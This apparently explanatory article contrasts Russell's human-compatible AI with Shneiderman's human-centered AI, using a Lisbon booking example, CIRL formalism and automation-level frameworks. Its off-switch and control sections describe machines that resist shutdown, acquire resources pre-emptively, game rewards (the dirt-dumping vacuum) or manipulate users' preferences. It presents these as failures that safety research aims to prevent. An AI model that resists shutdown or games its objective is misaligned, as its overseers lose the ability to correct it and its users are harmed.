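# Human-compatible AI and human-centered AI: two accounts of how AI can benefit people

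## What the two names refer to

Human-compatible AI and human-centered AI are two research programmes on how artificial intelligence can benefit people. Human-compatible AI was developed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues, who want machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences that the machines do not fully know. Human-centered AI, or HCAI, grew out of the study of how people use computers. In the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's version, designers should build AI that people control and that extends their abilities. The two names are easy to confuse. *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, a section of an AI textbook, includes both in a single question about how designers can create "human-centred AI or human-compatible AI", and cites both men.

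### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose a traveller asks a digital assistant to book a trip to Lisbon for next month's conference as cheaply as possible. The assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for 180 euros, and the journey takes nine hours, including a long wait between planes. A direct flight would have taken four hours and cost 260 euros. The traveller would gladly have paid the difference, but she didn't think to say so.

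Russell would look for the fault in the assistant's objective. The traveller asked for a low price, and the software caused the trouble by pursuing one effectively. He would instead make the objective whatever the traveller wants from the trip, and have the assistant start out uncertain what that is. It would then treat her typed request as evidence of what she wants, along with the flights she chose last year and the ones she cancelled. Its uncertainty would give it a reason to check with her before spending money she cannot get back. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell expects machines that are uncertain about human objectives to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off.

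Shneiderman would start with the screen, where the traveller typed one sentence and next saw a receipt. A better design would keep the candidate flights in view, with price and hours side by side, and give her sliders for her budget and the longest journey she will accept. An article in The Next Web (2022) on Shneiderman's book mentions controls of this sort, such as sliders for choosing music and checkboxes for narrowing a search in an online shop. The design would also confirm each step as it happened and hold the seat for a while before payment, so that she could change her mind. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, asks for interfaces that let users form, express and revise their intent through quick, incremental and reversible actions. The traveller can then see that the direct flight costs 80 euros more and pick it herself, without the software having to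 work out anything about her.

Either repair would have saved this trip. Russell's depends on good evidence about the traveller and sound inference from it, while Shneiderman's depends on the traveller looking at the screen and having the time and knowledge to choose.

### The people behind the names

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. In 2016 he and other academics founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The center has members at several universities, and its stated goal is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", meaning systems that researchers can prove mathematically, under stated assumptions, will benefit people.

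Shneiderman is an emeritus professor at the University of Maryland and was writing about user interface design in the 1980s. The movement around him is broader than his own work. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook for the field, Xu (2026) describes an approach meant to make AI augment and empower people rather than harm or replace them. Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates or collaborators, while Xu allows that an AI system can be a tool and possibly also a collaborator if people keep the leading role and final authority.

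### Objectives and preferences

In AI an *agent* is anything that perceives and acts. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies the word to people, robots, corporations and thermostats. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he notes that the technical term, unlike "travel agent", doesn't imply acting for someone else. The booking assistant is therefore an agent whether or not it benefits the traveller. One could describe Russell's programme as an attempt to make it also act on the traveller's behalf.

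An agent's *objective* is the result that its designers or users have set it to bring about. Designers often write the objective as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better results, and the agent selects the actions with the highest expected total reward. Russell uses the term *standard model* for building machines this way, to optimise a fixed objective that people supply. The same model is common outside AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function and statisticians minimise an expected loss, and in each case people define the quantity that the method minimises.

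*Preferences*, in Russell's usage, are a person's ranking of possible futures. He means complete futures, and gambles between them as well, so the traveller's preferences about Lisbon take in her sleep, the risk of a missed connection and whether she is home for dinner the evening before. Very little of this gets into a one-line request. To write down a preference that the machine does not know, researchers leave a blank in the reward function and call it θ. For a toy version of the trip, let θ be the value in euros that the traveller places on an hour saved:

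R_θ(trip) = −(price + θ × hours)

The cheap fare then scores −(180 + 9θ) and the direct flight −(260 + 4θ), so the direct flight is better for her whenever θ is above 16. An assistant built on the standard model uses a specific number in place of θ. In the story that number was zero, because only price counted.

An assistant of Russell's kind would instead work with a *probability distribution* over θ, which is a set of possible values with a probability for each. Say it begins with even odds between θ = 5 and θ = 30. The traveller's history shows that she once paid extra to fly direct. If people with θ = 30 do that in 80 per cent of such cases and people with θ = 5 in 20 per cent, then Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, raises the probability of θ = 30 from 50 to 80 per cent. The direct flight is now the better choice by 45 euros on average,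 but there is still a 20 per cent chance that it is the worse choice, by 55 euros. Asking the traveller before paying is therefore worth up to 11 euros on average, and if the interruption would bother her less than losing that amount, the assistant should ask.

Russell accepts that the whole distribution can be replaced with its average, here 25, when no further evidence can arrive, which leaves an ordinary fixed objective. When evidence can arrive, the replacement fails, because an assistant with 25 in place of θ would buy the direct flight and have no reason to ask anything. For Russell, the main difference between his model and the standard one is therefore that information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running. The formal version is the *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows. *When Intelligence Becomes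 Agency* (2026) summarises the game as one in which human behaviour becomes evidence about what the human values.

All this is part of *AI alignment*, the field that tries to make AI systems' goals agree with what people want. *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the worry with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which uses up every resource within reach, including those that people need. The Lisbon ticket is a harmless example of the same mistake.

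### Interfaces, automation and augmentation

Human-centered AI (HCAI) takes its vocabulary from *human-computer interaction*, the field that studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them. One of its terms is *interface*, which means everything through which a person sees what a system is doing and directs it. Xu traces the field to the early days of the personal computer, when designers built mainly for experts and often neglected everyone else. Work on HCAI also starts from the user. According to *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, people working on HCAI should ask how useful and interpretable a system is for its users before asking what it can do.

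AI does change the subject matter. According to Xu, older software followed fixed rules and waited for a person to start it, whereas AI systems give probabilistic output and can act without being prompted. An older booking program would do nothing about a cancelled flight until the user opened it. An AI assistant might rebook the user overnight, so the designer has to decide what the user should see in the morning and what can still be undone.

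*Automation* is the share of a task that the machine does. A website that lists fares automates the search, and an assistant that also pays automates the purchase. *Augmentation* means using a machine to increase what a person can do rather than replace them. Shneiderman argues that a designer need not trade one for the other, though people often talk as if they must. His two-dimensional framework for HCAI treats automation and human control as separate scales, and a design can score high on both. One of his examples is the mobile phone camera, which sets aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand. The user still sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to move the focus from a bush to the friend standing behind it.

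### Two meanings of "control"

Russell and Shneiderman both say that people must stay in control, and a good deal of their apparent disagreement comes from that one word.

*User control* is a person's ability to understand, direct, override and stop a system while using it. The *control problem* is how to keep power over machines more capable than people. Russell writes in his preface of retaining absolute power over machines more powerful than us. The Center for Human-Compatible AI says the problem is difficult because people cannot foresee the solutions such machines will develop, some of which may do irreversible harm.

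User control depends on whether the traveller can find the cancel button on the booking screen, whether she understands what it will cancel, and whether it works quickly enough to stop the payment. The control problem concerns a far more capable assistant that could predict she will press the button and act first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference pre-emptively, because it cannot reach its objective if someone stops it. A clearer button would not prevent this. Even a perfectly obedient assistant, though, is of little use to a traveller who cannot tell what it is about to buy.

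Real cases also separate the two. Boeing left an automatic flight-control system called MCAS out of the user manual for the 737 MAX and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. Shneiderman cites the crashes that followed as a case of excessive automation. User control had failed badly, though no one would call MCAS more capable than a pilot. Russell's favourite present-day case is the algorithm that selects posts on social media. Users can scroll past or block whatever they like, but the algorithm's objective is still clicks, which he argues it can increase by shifting people's tastes until they are easier to predict. His book lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, while his later chapter says only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism, a weaker claim that still supports the point about objectives.

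Separating the two meanings resolves some apparent disagreements. Shneiderman's claim that more automation need not mean less human control is about people operating cameras, cars and pain-relief pumps. Russell's warning that people may lose control is about machines that are more capable than people in general, so they could both be right. Their outlooks still differ, however. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) treats AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that people learned to manage, starting with fire and including horse-drawn wagons and steam engines. Russell thinks machines more intelligent than their makers would not fit this pattern. Unlike a steam engine, such machines could anticipate people's attempts to control them.

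Shneiderman (2021), in *Human Centered AI*, objects to algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, a job or parole but that people cannot see or directly influence. These cases fit neither meaning well. A mortgage applicant is not the user of the bank's software, so user control in the strict sense does not help her. The bank holds the power, and its software need not be especially intelligent to reject her application.

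### What the two programmes dispute

Three disputes survive the sorting out of terms.

One question about how AI can benefit people is whether a machine should infer what they want or they should tell it. A travel assistant that learns from past bookings saves the traveller some effort but may get her preferences wrong. One that she controls with sliders and checkboxes depends on her knowing what she wants and finding a control that expresses it.

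Russell and Shneiderman propose different ways to keep people in control. Russell would build the machine to be uncertain about human preferences, which is supposed to give it a reason to accept correction. Shneiderman relies on safeguards around the machine, including the interface, audit trails, safety practices at the companies that build the system, and oversight by independent bodies.

The two accounts differ on what counts as a benefit. In *Human Compatible*, Russell defines machines as beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. Shneiderman wants designs that support mastery and self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can get things done herself. Suppose an assistant arranges ten years of flawless trips for a traveller, who can then no longer plan one alone. If she does not mind, the assistant has satisfied her preferences very well, but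 her abilities have declined. Russell is uneasy about such a result too. In *If We Succeed* he describes a possible future in which people grow steadily more enfeebled as machines take over the management of civilisation.

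## Russell's programme: machines that are uncertain what people want

Russell traces the problem with AI to the field's definition of intelligence. People count as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and researchers applied the same definition to machines. The definition suits people well enough because they are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but machines have no such entitlement, so someone has to supply theirs. Under the standard model, a machine gives no weight to anything its objective omits. Russell concludes that people act irrationally when they deploy machines with fixed objectives that may well diverge from their own.

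### What goes wrong with a fixed objective

In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and he starves when the wish is granted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a similar danger in automation in 1960, writing that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

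A designer could reward a clean floor instead, but the robot might then do best by keeping the family out of the room. Presumably some objective for a vacuum cleaner is safe enough, and Russell allows that the standard model works wherever people can state everything relevant to what the machine can do. He thinks they have very little chance of managing this for machines in the real world, and notes that people in stories always use their third wish to undo the first two. An omission also does more harm when the machine is more capable, because it will find more ways of scoring well that its designer never considered.

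Maximising clicks on social media can reward an algorithm for changing users' tastes. Suppose a user with broad interests clicks on three posts in ten, but would click on six if she became absorbed in a single angry cause. Over a year, the algorithm gains a little by matching posts to her present tastes and much more by showing her posts that change them. Both look like success in the click data. Russell writes in *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from 2020, that with an objective like this, better AI produces a worse outcome. As evidence that algorithms actually change people in this way, he cites a magazine article that he co-wrote.

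### Three principles

*Human Compatible* proposes three principles for building machines, which Russell repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as it can. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that such a robot would have explained to Midas that he didn't really want everything turned to gold, maybe just a few objects he might point at.

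Strictly speaking, the machine still has a fixed objective, which is to do whatever the person would prefer. Only its estimate of what that involves changes. It also doesn't adopt the person's preferences as its own. A robot that watches its owner in the mornings could work out that she wants coffee, and it should then try to get her some without acquiring a taste for coffee itself. Economists study a similar relation between employers and employees, but an employee has desires of her own that the employer's incentives must account for, while the machine has no other interests to protect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that with a machine the whole difficulty comes from missing information, because if people could write down the right reward function, they could simply install it.

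Russell uses "behaviour" broadly to include choices, commands, requests, permissions and inaction, as well as the things people have made and the social structures they live in.

Russell argues in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a slide deck from 2019, that a machine this uncertain can still act. When its owner asks for coffee, it does not know how she feels about the carpet, the cat or the hedge outside. But her request, he says, is evidence that coffee is worth more to her than the machine would otherwise have assumed, and its ignorance about the hedge does no harm as long as it leaves the hedge alone. He argues that leaving things alone is usually good because the world is already roughly as people acting on their preferences have made it. However, much of the world is as it is by accident, or because the people who disliked it lacked the power to change it, and a machine with this default would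 tend to leave those things alone as well.

In his slides, Russell also applies the idea to software that labels photographs. Such software typically learns under a rule that treats all wrong labels as equally bad, so labelling a person as a gorilla counts as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. He proposes that the software start out uncertain about how bad each mistake is. It could then label the safe cases, answer "don't know" for others and ask people for more guidance.

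As the booking assistant with 25 in place of θ showed, uncertainty matters only while more evidence can arrive. In symbols, a machine that must choose among actions *a* with no further evidence to come can do no better than

max_a E[R_θ(a)]

Only the average reward of each action enters this expression. If some piece of evidence *e* will arrive before the machine has to act, it can pick a different action for each possible *e*, and its prospects are worth

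E_e[max_a E[R_θ(a) | e]]

If the delay does no harm, waiting for an answer is worth at least as much as choosing at once, and it is worth more whenever some possible answer would change the choice.

### The assistance game

The formal version comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a formalisation of one class of assistance games, a term that he uses more broadly. A CIRL game has two players, a person **H** and a machine **R**, and consists of

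M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Here S is the set of possible states of the world, and A^H and A^R are the sets of actions open to the person and the machine. T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players take actions a^H and a^R in state s. Θ is the set of preferences the person might have, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward both players receive. P₀ is the joint probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and it supplies the machine's prior. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

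A starting state and a reward parameter θ are drawn at random from P₀, and only the person sees θ. At each step, the person and the machine both observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The state then changes. Both policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the person's may also depend on θ. An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected value of Σ γ^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ).

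The person has reason to teach and the machine has reason to learn, because they share the reward and only the person knows what it is. The definition does not require either of them to do so.

Games in which the players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. The general cooperative problem is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, and general algorithms for it take time that grows doubly exponentially with its size. A CIRL game is easier because it contains only one private fact, θ. A hypothetical coordinator who sees everything both players see, but does not know θ, could direct them both. At each step she would give the machine an action and the person a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". Because the person follows a rule she wrote, she could tell from the person's action which values of θ have become more likely.

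The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single agent plans without seeing the whole state of the world. Its hidden states are the pairs (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. It follows that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the machine's current probabilities for θ, so the machine doesn't need to store the rest of the history.

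This reduction simplifies the problem, but what remains can still be enormous. With three actions and only ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at each step. The reduction also depends on the person and the machine having agreed beforehand how to interpret each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the person's side of that agreement.

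### Paperclips and staples

The same paper has an example small enough to solve by hand. A person needs office supplies, and her reward for p paperclips and s staples is θp + (1 − θ)s, where θ is between 0 and 1. She acts once and can make two items: [2,0], [1,1] or [0,2], with paperclips listed first. The machine watches and then acts once. It can make [90,0], [50,50] or [0,90], so it produces more items if it makes equal numbers of both. At the start, it treats all values of θ as equally likely.

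Russell's slides take θ = 0.49. The person slightly prefers staples, and if she were working alone she would make two of them.

| She makes | Worth to her | The machine then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2,0] | 0.98 | [90,0] | 44.10 | 45.08 |
| [1,1] | 1.00 | [50,50] | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| [0,2] | 1.02 | [0,90] | 45.90 | 46.92 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 immediately and gains 4.10 from what the machine does next. She uses her own small output to show the machine what she wants.

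The message works because the machine takes into account that she may be sending one. If it assumed that she simply made whatever she liked best, it would infer from [1,1] that θ was exactly 0.5, and from [0,2] only that θ was below 0.5. After [0,2], its best estimate would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples for a person who might barely care which she gets. Under the optimal pair of policies, she chooses [1,1] when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554. In that range the even choice is best, because it yields a total of 51 whatever θ is, against 92(1 − θ) for making only staples and 92θ for making only paperclips. On seeing [1,1], the machine infers that θ is in that range and makes 50 of each.

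The example proves that acting naturally in front of a learning machine is not always the best way to help it, but the loss here is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the optimal pair earns about 69.27, compared with 69.00 when she acts naturally, because the signal helps only in the 11 per cent of cases where θ is near the middle.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested for the effect in a more complicated problem. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. The robot inferred a reward function from the route, then started from a random position and collected rewards by itself. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location. An "instructive" demonstrator also visited the other good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either three or ten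 features to learn about, the robot fell less far short of a robot that knew θ after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment indicates how much teaching would help if people taught this way, but gives no evidence that they do.

### The off-switch game

Russell argues that a machine may have a reason to stop people from turning it off, which is most people's first idea for dealing with one that misbehaves. His standard example is a robot built only to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

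*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell also co-wrote, reduces the situation to one decision. The machine is considering an action worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case she either lets it proceed, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

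Russell's book illustrates the game with a hotel booking, an example that *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through. Alice's AI assistant, Rob, could book her an expensive hotel. Rob's prior for what the booking is worth to her is uniform between −40 and +60. The average is 10, so if Rob had to choose between booking and doing nothing, it would book. If Rob can also ask Alice first, there is a 60 per cent chance that the booking is worth between 0 and 60 to her, in which case she approves and gains 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and the payoff is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once. The extra 8 equals the expected loss that her refusals prevent, 0.4 × 20.

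The general argument takes one line. If Alice always approves when U is positive and always refuses when it is negative, waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Its advantage over the better of the two unilateral choices is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

and this cannot be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is strictly positive whenever the machine gives some probability to U being above zero and some to its being below. The machine then does best by leaving the switch working.

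Confidence weakens Rob's incentive to ask but doesn't remove it. If Rob's prior runs from −10 to +90, it is 90 per cent sure that Alice will like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is better by only half a point.

Rob benefits from letting Alice decide only because her decision reflects what she wants. Suppose that lightning, rather than Alice, cancelled 40 per cent of Rob's bookings regardless of their merit. Leaving itself exposed to lightning would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Rob would do better to book at once for 10. A machine that treated its owner as another random hazard would have the same reason to get around her. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach could at best make the machine indifferent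 between disabling the switch and turning itself off. Uncertainty about what people want improves on this by giving the machine a positive reason to leave the decision with the person.

The theorem depends on many assumptions. Alice must know what the action is worth to her and never choose wrongly. Rob must maximise her expected utility, revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule and understand her answer correctly. Waiting must have no downside, and her decision about the switch must be Rob's only source of further information. If Rob's prior rules out the possibility that the booking could hurt her, Δ falls to zero. The incentive can also disappear when people make mistakes, and Neth argues that a machine might not defer even if Alice is faultless.

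Designers cannot avoid this problem by making machines as uncertain as possible. In a version of the game where the machine receives a noisy estimate of what its customer wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it produces the most value when it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Greater uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

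### Why not learn the reward first?

A simpler approach would be to find out what people want and then build a machine to pursue it. Researchers had methods for the first step well before 2016. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward function would explain it. The grid experiment had the same two stages, a lesson and then the robot acting on its own.

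Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this arrangement as a special case of their game. Once the lesson is over, the machine can learn nothing more about θ, so its best policy is to maximise the reward for its average estimate. If it has learned from the person's behaviour only that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, it acts as if θ were 1/6. It is then a standard-model machine again, with a better-informed objective but no reason to ask people what they want.

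In the Lisbon example, an assistant that stopped learning after studying the traveller's history would buy the direct flight, which is worth 45 euros more to her on average than the cheap ticket. But if she is in meetings until six and the airline will hold a seat for free until midnight, an assistant that expects to hear from her can do better. It can hold the direct flight at noon, ask her in the evening, and release the seat if she would rather save the money. This plan is worth 56 euros more than buying the cheap ticket. It makes sense only for a machine that chooses its actions and questions together, because holding the seat is useful only if her answer can still change the booking. Such a machine also doesn't need to ask about seat colour or airline meals if they wouldn't affect what it does next.

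Rohin Shah and colleagues made the general case for assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Later researchers, including Russell, cite it as showing that an assistant that solves the combined problem can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward-learning algorithms.

Developers who train language models on human preferences have mostly separated learning the preferences from acting on them. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to their choices, and further training adjusts the model until its answers score highly. The reward function is then a fixed objective, and it reflects the judgements of the people who compared the answers rather than those of the model's later users. A chatbot trained this way can still ask a clarifying question if raters liked answers that did so, and it can use what a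 user has already typed to guess what she wants. But it asks because asking scored well in training, and the method gives it no explicit estimate of how useful this user's answer would be. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which Russell also co-wrote, presents assistance games as an alternative partly for this reason.

Fitting a reward function first and optimising it afterwards does have a practical advantage, since both are familiar problems, whereas an assistant that does both together has to plan for everything it might still learn.

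### More than one person

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine serves one person. Almost anything a capable machine does will also affect others, and Russell regards how to weigh their preferences as one of the most important open problems in his programme.

He begins with a result of the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Harsanyi showed that when everyone shares the same beliefs about the future, any such policy maximises a weighted sum of the individual rewards, though his result doesn't specify the weights. People also disagree about what will happen, and Russell, Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai showed in 2018 that a Pareto-optimal policy then shifts weight over time towards those whose predictions turn out to be correct. Both parties can welcome this arrangement at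 the outset because, as in a bet, each expects to be right. Some people will find it strange that poor forecasters end up with less influence over the machine.

Adding up rewards also assumes that they share a common scale. Russell mentions Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary being that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that a machine maximising the total would give it everything. He also describes what he calls the Somalia problem. A household robot that gave everyone's welfare equal weight would leave its owner to help people in Somalia who needed it more, so few customers would buy one.

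A further problem in *multi-principal assistance games*, where one machine helps several people, is that a person can gain by misleading the machine. Nobody has a reason to do this in the basic game, since both players have the same goal. Suppose that two colleagues share their supplies. Ana's θ is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.7, and the machine serves the average, 0.5. It makes [50,50], which is worth 50 to each of them. If Ana pretends that her θ is 0, the average drops to 0.35 and the machine makes 90 staples. She now gets 63 and Ben gets 27, so their combined reward falls from 100 to 90, even though the machine worked as designed. When a machine serves several people, the third principle, that behaviour reveals preferences, needs some protection against people who behave strategically.

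*Human Compatible* rejects one obvious solution, loyal AI, in which each machine serves only its owner, because an owner who cares nothing for others would then have a machine that cares nothing for them either. The economist Robin Hanson objects to ruling such machines out in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. His objection has some merit, since a lawyer also works for one client, and the law limits what she may do for him without requiring her to weigh the interests of the whole population. But the comparison depends on the law keeping up with the machine, and Russell doubts whether anyone could enforce good design at all. He compares the problem to controlling malware, where he finds the record discouraging.

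In his slides, Russell proposes that machines should give no weight to preferences for other people's suffering, and he includes pride and envy along with sadism. Pride and envy are harder to exclude than sadism because they are mixed into many ordinary wants. If someone wants a better house than their brother-in-law has, a machine would need some way to separate the wish for a good house from the wish to outdo him. The proposal also departs from the first principle as Russell states it, because a machine that discards some human preferences is applying a moral standard that did not come from those preferences.

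### People who change their minds

In the CIRL game, θ is drawn once and stays fixed. But people's preferences change with experience, and Russell thinks any adequate theory has to allow for this, if only because babies are not born with adult preferences. He suggests that children acquire many of their preferences through something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting preferences that would explain the behaviour of the people around them.

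This leaves a machine unsure which version of a person it should help. In 2022, Russell asked whether it should serve a person as she was that year, as she would be in 2035, or some average over time. A student who hates the violin at twelve may be very glad at thirty that someone made her practise, but a machine that acted on the adult's preferences would override the child's for years.

Changing preferences also create a loophole in the first principle. A machine whose objective is to satisfy preferences can do better either by improving the world or by making people easier to satisfy. Russell recognizes the danger and notes that people in power have long used propaganda to do the same. The recommendation algorithm that shifts its users' tastes is another example. Replacing clicks with satisfied preferences as its objective would not by itself remove the incentive, since making people content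 with less might be easier than giving them more of what they originally wanted. An assistance game would need a further rule about which changes in preference are legitimate, and Russell lists this among his unsolved problems.

### The theory in 2026

A decade after the CIRL paper, Russell's group was still working on how to compute optimal assistance. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, observe that earlier work had described optimal assistance and produced algorithms that do well in tests. But nobody had an efficient learning algorithm with a proof that it would play such games well. They supply one for a simplified game that repeats over T rounds. In each round the person learns her current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. No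 state carries over from one round to the next.

They compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of that benchmark, about 63 per cent, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is about 0.1 per round. If the person and the assistant begin with a shared code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, or about 0.01 per round over the same 10,000 rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists do not expect.

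This is more guarded than the 2019 slides, in which Russell called provably beneficial AI both possible and desirable. The guarantee covers a pair of algorithms, one for the assistant and one for the person. The person has to compute a good joint plan from the history of her own preferences and change it rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant learns the exact reward after every round. In practice, users do not compute joint plans, and they rarely report their satisfaction as a number.

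Unlike the original, the 2026 model lets θ change from round to round. But it fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect what the person will want later. When preferences may respond to earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well. Their result concerns an adversary who picks the preferences to cause as much trouble as possible, and real people may be easier to help. Still, their guarantee does not cover a social media user whose tastes shift with what the algorithm shows her.

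## The human-centered programme: high automation under user control

Shneiderman's programme does not need a formal account of what people want, because people with good controls can act on their own preferences, including new ones, without a machine having to estimate θ. He thinks the obstacle is a belief among engineers that the more a machine does, the less its user can decide. If the engineers are right, people can benefit from capable AI only by giving up control of it.

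### Ten levels of automation

The belief owes much to a list of ten levels of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1, a person does everything without help. In the version that *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reprints, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

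For the trip to Lisbon, a level 3 assistant would show the traveller a few flights. At level 5 it would suggest one and buy it if she approved, and at level 6 it would buy it unless she objected within a set time. At level 7 it would buy the flight and tell her afterwards. She has less say over the purchase at each step.

Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. That year he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer could then automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. Shneiderman thinks this refinement still implies that full automation is the goal. He makes the same complaint about the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which runs from level 0, where the driver does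 everything, to level 5, where the car drives itself anywhere. He notes that some manufacturers are so committed to level 5 that they leave out the steering wheel and brake pedal.

Shneiderman once taught the one-dimensional view himself. In slides for a talk, he contrasts the first edition of his interface design textbook (1986), which discussed "balancing" automation and human control, with the sixth edition (2016), which discusses ensuring human control while increasing automation (Shneiderman, 2021).

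### Two axes

Shneiderman's 2020 framework has one axis for computer automation and another for human control. He illustrates it with pain relief for hospital patients, describing a design for each of the four combinations of high and low automation and control.

| Automation | Human control | Other examples | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clock, mousetrap | A drip regularly delivers a fixed dose |
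| High | Low | Airbag, pacemaker | A machine sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| Low | High | Piano, bicycle | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lockout blocks another for 6 to 10 minutes |
| High | High | Phone camera | The patient squeezes the trigger, and software chooses a dose that suits her and her disease |

An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it. Shneiderman accepts low human control in such cases, provided that designers test the device extensively and keep monitoring it in use. Much of the pleasure of playing the piano comes from getting better at it, and a piano that played itself would take that away. He recommends the last row of the table for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary, rather than for everything. He expects some tasks to need less human control as their surroundings become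 standardised, the way elevator shafts have.

The pain pump is a good example of why a design should combine automation with user control. Sensors can track a patient's movements and body signs, but not how much pain she feels. She knows that, and the trigger lets her act on it. The software can allow for things she may not know, such as how her illness changes the safe dose. In the most advanced design, the pump also explains its limits to her, while staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps and review their records. Russell's assistance game starts from a similar division of knowledge. With the pump, a trigger makes up for much of what the sensors miss, at least for patients who can use it sensibly. Shneiderman mentions dangers with young and old patients.

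### The phone camera and four types of control

Suppose a woman wants a picture of her son blowing out his birthday candles. On a fully manual camera she has to set the focus, aperture and exposure herself, and unless she is skilled, the candles will be out before she finishes. A phone handles those settings instantly and shows her roughly what the picture will look like before she takes it, while she chooses the framing, zoom and moment. The added automation gives her more control over the picture, which is the strongest argument for treating automation and human control as separate axes.

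Shneiderman describes four types of control that designers can use to get this result. With *shared control*, the person handles some features and the machine handles others, as the photographer and the phone do. Similarly, in satellite navigation, the driver enters a destination, the software proposes routes that take account of traffic, and the driver can choose the scenic one.

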